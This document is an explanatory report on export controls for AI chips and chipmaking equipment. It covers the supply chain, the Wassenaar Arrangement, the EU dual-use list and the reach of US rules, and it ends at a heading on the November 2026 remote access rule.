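# The WTO, the G7 and unilateral export controls on AI compute

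## Chips, export controls and the bodies that might coordinate them

An export control forbids firms to send certain goods abroad, or requires them to get a government licence first. Governments have for decades controlled exports of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States introduced controls aimed at China on the chips that matter most for artificial intelligence (AI) and on the machines that make them. It has revised these rules several times since, mostly without first reaching agreement with the other countries whose firms supply the chip industry.

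Every advanced AI chip depends on work done in more than one country. If firms in the other countries involved keep selling what American firms may not, the American rule costs American firms money and changes little else. This is why there is interest in acting jointly, and in two bodies where some or all of the governments concerned already meet. Nearly every trading country belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Group of Seven (G7) is a club of seven rich democracies in which the European Union (EU) also takes part.

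### Why governments control chips and not software

Compute means the processing power used to train and run AI systems, and also the chips and data centres that supply it. To train a model, a developer feeds it enormous amounts of data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware per copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards.

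More compute has reliably produced more capable systems. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew about 350-million-fold in thirteen years. A government that wants to hold back a rival's AI could in principle restrict access to compute, data, algorithms or skilled people, but only compute has all four properties that make control practical.

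AI compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needs permits and a power connection. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip working for one user cannot do the same work for another. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. A handful of firms control the key steps in making the chips.

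Software is harder to control than chips. Barnett puts the weights of the largest openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on a drive that anyone can buy, and copying them costs almost nothing. Algorithms spread even more easily. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

The advantage of chips is one of degree, though. A satellite can find a data centre without revealing what runs inside it. Most AI developers rent chips from cloud companies, so a rule that covers only hardware shipments does not restrict remote use. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. The estimates Barnett collects run from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year, too wide a range to say with much confidence how long a given chip threshold will stay meaningful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*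 (2026), a survey of the proposals, reasonably objects that many of them take the technical means of control for granted.

### Who makes what

The leading designers of AI chips, Nvidia and AMD, are American. So are Cadence and Synopsys, which sell chip design software. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts the US share of the design stage at 85% and China's at 5%.

Nvidia and AMD design these chips but own no factories to make them, so TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) etches the designs into silicon wafers in Taiwan. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all of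 this memory. closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an anonymous compilation whose figures are best read as rough, puts the two Korean firms at about 88% of the market. Finally, a packaging plant, usually TSMC's own, joins the processor and memory into one unit.

Memory was the bottleneck in 2026. Epoch AI found that all three makers had effectively sold their whole output, and large customers were reportedly offering to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Advanced wafers were less scarce, because the four big AI chip designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment took much of the remainder. A government that wants to restrict AI chips therefore has to single out particular chips, because restricting everything an advanced factory makes would mostly affect other products.

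The factories depend on machines and materials from elsewhere. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns. The main makers of the machines that deposit layers of material, etch them away and inspect the result are Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japanese firms also make more than 90% of the world's photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that lithography requires, if closelooknet's figure is right. EconPol's *Mutual Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* counts Germany among nine countries that dominate trade in chipmaking equipment and materials.

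The AI chip supply chain is unusually narrow, even compared with the nuclear industry's. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear supplier states control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

The supply chain is narrow only at the top end, however. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found that five economies, including China, have nearly 90% of the manufacturing capacity for chips of all kinds. The trade news site Evertiq (2025) credits China with 24% of the world's wafer fabrication and 30% of assembly and testing, but only 6% of chip design and 3% of design software and licensed designs. China therefore already has a large chip industry but lacks the advanced tier. It needs chipmaking machines to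 build that tier, so controls on chips alone would not achieve much for long.

The supply chain is narrow enough that five or six governments could together control almost every important product in it. But where two countries make comparable products, either can undo the other's restriction through backfill, meaning sales that replace what the restricting country no longer supplies. Backfill is possible for etching tools but not for ASML's most advanced machines.

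### How an export licence works

A government that controls exports publishes a control list, which describes in technical terms the goods that need a licence. An exporter checks its product against the list and, if the product is on it, applies to the licensing authority. In the United States, this is usually the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The application states what the goods are, where they are going, who will receive them and what the recipient will do with them. Officials then approve the sale, refuse it, or approve it with conditions such as a ban on resale. The government often announces in advance how it is inclined to decide, for example that it will presume refusal. A firm that ships without a required licence risks fines, and its managers may risk prison.

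Suppose a company wants to export a server with eight AI chips. Control by item depends on the chips themselves. The US rules set performance thresholds, and in 2022 they made an exception for consumer-grade chips such as those in gaming computers. Under control by destination, the company may be free to send the server to Japan but need a licence to send it to China. A government can also control exports by end user, naming particular companies or laboratories that cannot receive even fairly ordinary goods without a licence. Under control by end use, an exporter that knows the server will help to design missiles may need a licence even if the hardware appears on no list.

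Export controls based on a chip's model or destination are much easier to apply than those based on its user or use. A customs officer can check the model number and delivery address against the paperwork. Who actually uses the chip, and for what, depends on what happens after delivery, in a country where the exporting government has no officers.

People often confuse export controls with sanctions, which they resemble. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, described the traditional distinction in June 2026. Export controls apply to all recipients and are meant to stop the spread of dangerous weapons and protect international security. Groups of supplier states, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, agree on lists of goods to control for that purpose. Sanctions target a particular state or buyer and aim to change its behaviour.

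The US chip controls combine features of sanctions and export controls. Like a sanction, they concentrate on one country, but they have mostly aimed to deny China a capability and keep the American lead. A government that imposes a sanction implies that it will lift the measure if the other side changes course, whereas one that withholds chips to keep a rival's military weaker makes no such offer, at least until it starts to trade licences for concessions. Bromley and Maletta observe that the Trump administration has used export controls as leverage in trade talks with China. China has used its own controls on critical minerals in similar ways.

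Tariffs are less similar to export controls. A tariff is a tax, nearly always on imports, that raises revenue for the government and makes foreign goods more expensive but still lets them in. An export control stops a country's own firms from selling certain goods abroad, and the first people to lose money are usually in that country.

### The WTO and the G7

The WTO opened in 1995 as the successor to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1940s treaty that it still administers in updated form. Its 166 members account for more than 98% of world trade. They include every economy in the chip supply chain above, among them China, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Taiwan joined as a separate customs territory because most governments do not recognise it as a state. WTO rules are legally binding, but the WTO stresses that the members enforce them themselves. If a government breaks the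 rules, other members may impose trade sanctions on it with the authorisation of the membership as a whole.

WTO members adopt new rules by consensus. The Hinrich Foundation's *How does the WTO’s consensus-based decision-making process work?* explains that consensus exists when no member formally objects. Any one of the 166 members can therefore block a decision, and a common rule on chip exports would at least require China not to object. Progress is slow even on less sensitive subjects. The WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala warned members that progress across the negotiating areas remained too slow. The next conference of ministers is due in 2028.

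The G7's members are the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy, and the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission attend for the EU. It began in 1975 as a meeting of leaders about the oil crisis, and it is still more or less a meeting. No treaty founded it, and the French Foreign Ministry's *France’s action in the G7* (2026) states that it has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". The government that holds the yearly presidency sets the agenda and pays for the work. France held the presidency in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027. The promises leaders make at a summit are not legally binding, and each government has to carry them out under its own legislation.

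The G7's small size should make agreement easier, and sometimes it has, as with the joint sanctions on Russia after 2022. Members have found agreement harder lately. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* notes that the 2026 summit in Évian, like the one before it, ended without a joint communiqué, although the leaders issued separate statements on subjects such as critical minerals.

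A plainer difficulty is that only two of the five economies that matter most for chips, the United States and Japan, are full members of the G7. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, is outside the group. So is South Korea, which attended the 2025 and 2026 summits only as a guest. The Netherlands takes part only through the EU, and this link is weaker than it sounds because the Dutch government, not the European Commission, grants or refuses ASML's export licences. In 2025 the scholars Victor Cha, John Hamre and John Ikenberry proposed adding South Korea and Australia and creating a permanent secretariat, the G7 Research Group reports. Taiwan was not among the additions they named.

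### Five coordination tasks

Governments that want to coordinate their controls on compute have five separate tasks, and an international body can be good at one of them and useless for the rest.

1. **Agreeing on controlled items.** Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States compete with Tokyo Electron in Japan in machines for etching wafers. If Washington puts a type of etching machine on its control list and Tokyo does not, a Chinese factory can buy the Japanese one.
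2. **Agreeing on permitted recipients.** Two governments may list the same machine and still disagree about who can have it. Samsung and SK Hynix own memory factories in China. One supplier may see such a plant as a trusted Korean customer, another as a site on Chinese soil from which know-how will leak.
3. **Sharing information and enforcement.** A dealer can buy AI chips lawfully in one country, ship them to a second and smuggle them from there into China. Each customs service sees one leg of the journey. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal record at all, so the only way to reconstruct the route may be for several governments to pool what they know.
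4. **Sharing costs.** A ban on sales of EUV lithography machines to China falls on one company, ASML, and one country. The industry body ChipNL CC values the Dutch chip sector at €33.6 billion, of which equipment makes up almost €20 billion. The security benefit, if there is one, goes to every ally, including those that gave up no sales.
5. **Settling disputes.** The United States claims authority over some foreign-made goods that contain American technology. If it applied that claim to a machine that ASML builds in the Netherlands, the Dutch government might answer that the licence is its own to grant, and the two would need some way to settle the matter other than pressure. With China the quarrel goes deeper, because China objects to the controls as such, and a forum that is to settle that quarrel has to have China in it.

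## How supplier governments agree common control lists

Of the five coordination tasks, governments have practised agreeing on controlled items the longest. They do this outside both the WTO and the G7, in four small groups of supplier states called the multilateral export control regimes. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, including chips and chipmaking machines. The other three are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime.

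### CoCom and its vetoes

Wassenaar's stricter predecessor was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its European allies set it up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union and its allies, and Communist China soon became a target too. CoCom met in Paris, was not based on a treaty and kept its proceedings secret. By the end it had 17 members, including Japan and Australia.

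A member that wanted to sell one of the more sensitive listed goods to a Communist country had to ask the committee for an exception, which any other member could veto. The United States used its veto the most. CoCom thus handled two of the five tasks, since its members agreed on both which items to control and who could have them.

CoCom was much weaker on enforcement. In 1957 Britain decided it was losing too much trade because of an extra-strict list for China and stopped applying the list. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg used false paperwork to sell the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that could shape quieter submarine propellers. When the sale came to light in 1987, CoCom could not punish anyone. Japanese prosecutors prosecuted Toshiba Machine, and the US Congress imposed trade sanctions on both companies.

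CoCom ended because its target, the Soviet Union, had broken up. The members now wanted Russia as a trading partner and, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, decided to help remove the obstacles to Russia's access to high technology. They began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and closed CoCom in March 1994, but kept their existing restrictions in place until they agreed on the new body in December 1995. They admitted Russia as a founding member.

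### How an item gets onto the Wassenaar list

The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 with 33 states. It now has 42, according to its head of secretariat, Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*. The United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany all belong. China and Taiwan do not, so TSMC's home government has no vote on its control list.

Suppose Japan wants other suppliers to control a new type of etching machine. Its officials draft an entry that describes the machine by measurable properties and circulate it to the other members. The Experts Group, made up of technical and licensing specialists, then negotiates the wording. The specialists may ask whether the machine has real military uses, whether the thresholds would catch ordinary factory equipment, and whether firms in non-member countries already sell something similar. If they agree on a text, it goes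 to the plenary, which usually meets in Vienna each December. Entries are adopted there by consensus, so a single member can block one.

Once members adopt an entry, each government still has to write it into its own regulations, and its own officials then decide on each licence application. A Japanese official and a Dutch one can apply the same entry to the same Chinese buyer and reach opposite decisions without either country breaking a commitment. Members gave up CoCom's veto over one another's exports when they founded Wassenaar, and they have not adopted a replacement for it.

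Members tell one another about some of their licensing decisions. Under the founding rules, they report when they refuse to license a dual-use export to a buyer outside the group. For a shorter list of sensitive goods, a member must also report within 60 days if it approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the previous three years. This gives governments some warning of backfill, but the second government is free to approve the sale, and the first may learn of it only after the licence is issued. Members also exchange information on risky arms flows and on their experience with licensing and enforcement.

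Nobody can compel a member to do any of this properly. Wassenaar has no inspectors, no penalties, no procedure for ruling on complaints and no fund for countries whose firms lose sales. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five international security agreements and found that Wassenaar can only coordinate policy and share good practice, whereas the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies can send inspectors. The other export control regimes are no stricter about licences. At its June 2026 plenary, the Australia Group (2026) restated that participants keep "sovereign control over their licensing and enforcement measures".

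### Where the process breaks

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals for new entries. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI say Russia's veto is arguably the most serious problem facing the regimes. Russia also belongs to the nuclear and missile groups, though not to the Australia Group. The rules let any member withhold its consent, so Wasil and colleagues seem wrong to list Russia's blocking as non-compliance.

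Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can still agree on controls for uncontroversial goods. At their plenary of 3–4 December 2025, they revised entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes no change to the entries for AI chips or the machines that make them. The next plenary, which is to mark the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary, was due in Vienna in December 2026.

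Removing Russia would not make the process fast. Bromley and Maletta note that negotiations over new entries are often lengthy even when nobody uses a veto. National law then adds further delay. The EU brought the regimes' 2025 decisions into force on 20 November 2026, almost a year after the Vienna plenary. That is a long delay for AI chips, though it may be acceptable for items such as parachutes.

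The United States has become a less reliable participant. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and, in words quoted by Bromley and Maletta, "significantly curtailed staff-level engagement with foreign governments". They write that under President Biden, US controls went beyond the agreed lists, but the United States still actively supported the regimes. An absent delegation does more harm in the Experts Group than in the plenary, because specialists must be present to defend a threshold against objections.

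Wassenaar's country-neutral lists would be a further obstacle even if Russia left and the Americans came back. They describe goods without specifying who may buy them. Wassenaar's stated aim is to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms, and under its founding rules members will not direct it against any state or group of states. The American chip controls, however, single out China. If Wassenaar adopted a well-drafted entry for AI chips, every member would have to require export licences for them, but could still approve every sale to China.

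### Matching national lists

Governments that support a blocked entry now bypass the plenary by each adopting the text that the experts discussed, or something close to it, as a national control. Spain, France, Britain and Canada were among those that did so in 2023 and 2024, for goods such as quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and industrial 3D printers. SIPRI attributes the growing number of such controls directly to the Russian veto. The Dutch and Japanese rules on chipmaking equipment also go beyond the Wassenaar list, though American pressure contributed substantially to them.

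Matching lists have the advantage that a reluctant member cannot block them, but they have no common legal text. One government may copy an entry months before its neighbour does, and in the meantime buyers can go to the neighbour. Another may set a slightly higher threshold or leave out spare parts. Nothing obliges a government to keep an entry when its own manufacturers complain.

The United States tried to give other governments a reason to adopt equivalent controls. In September 2024 the Commerce Department introduced controls on quantum computers, several kinds of chipmaking equipment, the technology for an advanced type of transistor, and metal 3D printers. The rule required a licence for exports to every country, but created a licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls, for countries that the department judged to have equivalent controls. The department decides this item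 by item, so a country may qualify for quantum computers but not for etching machines.

If a government outside the arrangement adopts the matching control, its laboratories and factories can buy the American product without waiting for a licence; otherwise they have to apply for one. The exception therefore rewards governments for controlling the same items, without requiring a vote, and Russia has no say in it. But the United States alone decides whose controls are equivalent and when to change the list of eligible countries. The rule left out AI chips because earlier American controls already covered them.

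### The EU's dual-use list

The EU has gone furthest towards turning matching controls into shared law. Annex I of its 2021 dual-use regulation is a control list that binds all 27 member states directly, although national authorities still decide on licences. EU governments authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, about 3% of all goods sold outside the bloc, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

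The Commission usually updates Annex I once a year through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within two months. These acts can only carry over commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes or in treaties, so for years a Russian veto in Vienna also kept an item off the EU's common list.

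In a White Paper of January 2024, the European Commission called for a way to add items that some regime members had blocked but the others supported. According to Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*, the Commission suggested that the existing power might already be enough. The member states gave it a basis for using that power on 23 May 2025, when they informed it that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) cites this declaration as a reason for the new list, which took effect in November 2025.

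The legal argument is ingenious but a little strained, because the states made a commitment as Wassenaar members that Wassenaar had not adopted, and one of the 27, Cyprus, is not a member. In practice the EU replaced a requirement for agreement among 42 states, including Russia, with agreement among its own 27. The additional items have numbers in a "500" series. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains that this series marks goods that the regimes had not agreed to control and that the EU included for the first time.

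One of the new entries, 3A501.a.16, covers AI chips. It applies to any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, with more credit for calculations on longer numbers:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 appears because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest score. If the chip contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

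A chip that performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 750 × 8 = 6,000 and just meets the entry's threshold. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion and scores roughly 15,800. The regulation also includes a 16-bit example, 300 trillion operations per second, which it wrongly lists as meeting the threshold, since 300 × 16 is only 4,800. The US chip rules use 4,800 as a threshold, so the example appears to be left over from an American text.

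Nvidia's older A100 scores about 5,000, which puts it above the American threshold of 4,800 but below the 2025 European threshold of 6,000. Two governments can therefore use the same formula and still control different chips. The effect on China's supply is probably small, since Europe designs few AI chips and the European entry mainly affects chips that pass through Europe. Even so, a plenary would have forced the two sides to close this kind of gap.

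The Commission repeated the exercise in 2026. Its update, published on 19 November and in force the next day, extended the list of integrated circuits. According to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide by a customs software company, it also added equipment for EUV lithography, for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, and for cleaning single wafers. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the update again combined decisions of the regimes with extra commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar. This procedure, which looked like a one-off repair in 2025, is becoming the normal one.

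A member state that wants to go further can also keep a national list. It notifies the Commission of the list, the Commission publishes it, and any other member state may then require a licence for the same goods. The July 2026 compilation contained lists from three countries. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes the Dutch list as focused on chipmaking equipment, the Finnish list as covering processors such as GPUs and TPUs, the main types of AI chip, and the Spanish list as ranging from quantum computers to surveillance systems. Unless an entry states otherwise, these controls apply to every destination outside the EU. Other member states do not have to adopt them, so differences between EU countries can persist.

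EU law largely separates the list of controlled goods from the rules on who may receive them. The list, Annex I, is as country-neutral as Wassenaar's. A separate annex grants general authorisations, which are standing permits to export certain goods to certain destinations without an individual licence. The Commission removed Russia from those destinations by delegated act in May 2022, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The EU can therefore treat one country differently when its members agree to, as they did over Russia, but each national licensing office still decides on chip exports to China.

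### Keep the regimes or replace them

Some officials concluded that a forum with Russia in it could not be fixed. WorldECR (2024), a trade publication on export controls, summarised an analysis of a possible "Wassenaar minus one" by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In January 2024, American and European officials had discussed whether to exclude Russia or carry on without it. The case for doing so is that decisions require unanimity and that a body with one plenary a year cannot keep up with chip technology. Other proposals would create a new, smaller group of suppliers.

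Bromley and Maletta disagree, pointing out that the regimes still function and that none of the proposed alternatives has gained much support. Many non-members copy the regimes' lists, so an agreed entry applies well beyond the 42 governments that negotiated it. Even the failed proposals were useful, because members could use Wassenaar to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing that states and the EU later adopted themselves. Bromley and Maletta also worry about legitimacy, because an exporter or a neutral government can more readily accept a control that applies to everyone for a shared security reason than one that a single country imposes to gain an advantage in trade talks.

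Their argument about discussion is good, and the 500 series supports it, but it is a stronger reason to keep the experts' meetings than to keep the consensus rule, since the members who wanted those controls got them without a vote in the plenary. The strength of the argument about reach depends on the product. For rifles or machine tools, which many countries make, a list that dozens of governments copy justifies a long delay. For advanced chips, five or six governments matter most, including Taiwan's, and a rule that arrives two years late may describe hardware that nobody wants any more. Wassenaar is therefore easier to defend as a regime for conventional arms than for compute.

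### China outside the room

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and applied in the same decade to join Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the missile regime. The applications stalled as existing members worried about what Chinese firms were selling and to whom, and China gradually lost interest. The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) reports that people in China see Wassenaar as hostile and humiliating, and that it has helped drive the country's push for self-reliance in defence technology.

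A Chinese white paper on arms control, published at the end of 2025, stressed China's active part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and its contacts with the other three export control regimes. Bromley and Maletta suggest that members could review the pending applications, hoping that small steps would bring China's own export controls back towards the agreed lists. Those controls now go far beyond the lists, especially on critical minerals, and China has not publicly acknowledged how far.

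Admitting China to the Wassenaar Arrangement has some merit for minerals, because importing countries would gain a forum where they could ask for the technical reasons behind export controls. It is much less promising for chips. Wassenaar admits new members by consensus, so the United States could block China's membership. If China did join, it could veto any new control-list entry on AI chips or the machines that make them, as Russia already can.

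## How United States chip controls reach other countries

The United States keeps its own control list and applies parts of it to goods that foreign companies make abroad. The rules are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues and enforces. An exporter has to establish first whether a chip falls under American jurisdiction, and then whether the sale needs a licence. Many chips under American jurisdiction can go to most of the world without one.

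### The list entries and the TPP score

Entry 3A090 on the American list covers AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them, so an exporter cannot avoid the rules by shipping a finished server. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the current thresholds. The top category, 3A090.a, covers any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density, TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from many small chips that each scored below 4,800. A second category covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips, and a third, added later, covers high-bandwidth memory.

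BIS calculates TPP with the formula that the EU later adopted, 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. The operations per second that chip makers publish already include the factor of 2, so the calculation shortens to:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold. Nvidia also advertises a rate about twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but only the ordinary rate counts under the regulation. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 2,250 × 16, or 36,000.

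### Country groups and named companies

BIS sorts countries into groups, and most licence requirements refer to a group instead of naming countries. Country Group D:5 matters most for chips. It contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules add Macau to this group and treat Hong Kong as part of China. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain further countries that raise security or missile concerns.

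Since November 2023, an exporter has also needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the buyer's own address is elsewhere. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet company therefore counts as a Chinese buyer.

The Entity List is the main American export control that targets specific end users. Suppliers usually need a licence to send a listed company anything under American jurisdiction. In November 2026 the United States added Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, and six affiliates in the region because it suspected them of diverting Nvidia hardware to China, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

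### How a foreign-made chip comes under American law

Under the de minimis rule, US export controls apply to a foreign-made product if controlled US parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea. If a $200,000 server contains $40,000 worth of controlled US parts, their share is 20%, which exceeds the 10% threshold but not the 25% one. For some sensitive goods, BIS has set the permitted share at zero.

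Most AI chips come under American law through the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how a chip was made. It covers a foreign-made chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds if the maker produced it directly with certain US technology or software, or if a major piece of equipment in the factory is itself a product of such technology or software. The de minimis rule would miss most of these chips, since TSMC makes them in Taiwan and they need not contain any American parts.

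Practically every advanced factory meets that second condition. Chip designers rely on software from Cadence and Synopsys, and the factories rely on machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research. A manufacturer would have to replace all of them to escape the rule, which no leading-edge factory has done. In 2020 the United States used a version of the rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and in October 2022 BIS extended the approach to AI chips and supercomputers.

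### A sale from Taiwan to Malaysia

Suppose a French company designs an AI chip with a TPP of 10,000 and has TSMC make it in Taiwan. The French company then sells 1,500 of the chips to a Malaysian data-centre operator. No American company takes part in the sale, and the chips never pass through the United States.

At 10,000, the chip is above the 4,800 threshold, so it falls under 3A090.a. It contains no American parts, but TSMC made it with American machines, so the foreign direct product rule places it under American jurisdiction. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence to send such chips to Malaysia. The French company has to apply to BIS for that licence and also meet any requirements under Taiwanese law.

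If the Malaysian data centre belonged to an American cloud company, the sale would not need a licence, although the exporter would have to report it. A sale to a Japanese company for its own use would not need one either. But the sale would need a licence if the buyer in Japan had a Chinese parent or was on the Entity List. It would also need one if the seller knew that the Japanese data centre would rent all 1,500 chips to a Chinese firm, because the chips' combined TPP of 15 million exceeds the new remote access limit of 12 million.

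TSMC has to make its own checks before it ships anything. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a unless BIS recognises the designer as trustworthy or the foundry can show that the chip does not belong there. The November 2026 rule gives the foundry fewer ways to show this if the designer is based in a country for which AI chips need a licence.

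The United States can apply these controls without the consent of France or Taiwan. BIS can fine a foreign company or cut it off from American goods and technology, and a chip designer that lost its Cadence and Synopsys software would struggle to design its next product. Where the foreign direct product rule works, it works because American suppliers are hard to replace. This dependence also gives companies and governments elsewhere a reason to look for replacements.

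### October 2022 to May 2026

In October 2022, the first version of entry 3A090 covered chips that scored at least 4,800 for processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links but similar processing power to the restricted models. In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed condition and added a performance density criterion. It also extended the licence requirement to country groups D:1 and D:4, apart from some close partners, and to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate.

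BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) added high-bandwidth memory to the control list, which mattered most to SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. It also created new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, but exempted equipment shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries from one of them.

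In its last days, the Biden administration tried to impose much broader controls. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere and rationed them by country. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed compared it to the Allies' rationing in the First World War. A small group of American allies would have had nearly free access, and arms-embargoed countries none. Dozens of others, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, would have had national caps measured in cumulative total processing performance (TPP).

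The rule included a licence exception for small purchases, which allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. BIS also created a control on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, the first time it had put model weights on its list.

Companies and allied governments protested against the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement "in the future", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. BIS sent a draft replacement for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

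In the meantime, the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed an older control. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China, after President Trump had agreed to such sales in return for a 25% fee. Officials now decide case by case if a chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The two chips that Trump had named fall within these limits. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, the same as the H100, and AMD's MI325X has about 20,900. Nvidia's B200 is far above the TPP limit.

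The Diffusion Rule formally remained law throughout this period. Pillsbury reports that in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule. A more practical problem came to light in May 2026, because the Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad to a different part of the regulations. Exporters asked whether BIS had also suspended that requirement when it suspended the rule.

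Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes how the confusion became a scandal. On 29 May, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington, alleging that Chinese companies could now obtain the most advanced chips freely. On Sunday 31 May, BIS issued guidance confirming that exporters still needed a licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) interprets the guidance as confirming that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed. Officials still argued among themselves about whether their policy had left a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

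BIS's reading of the law is plausible, but BIS caused the confusion. For about a year it had told companies to disregard a rule that by then contained the provision it wanted them to obey. A foreign distributor could easily have got the requirement wrong, in good faith or not.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

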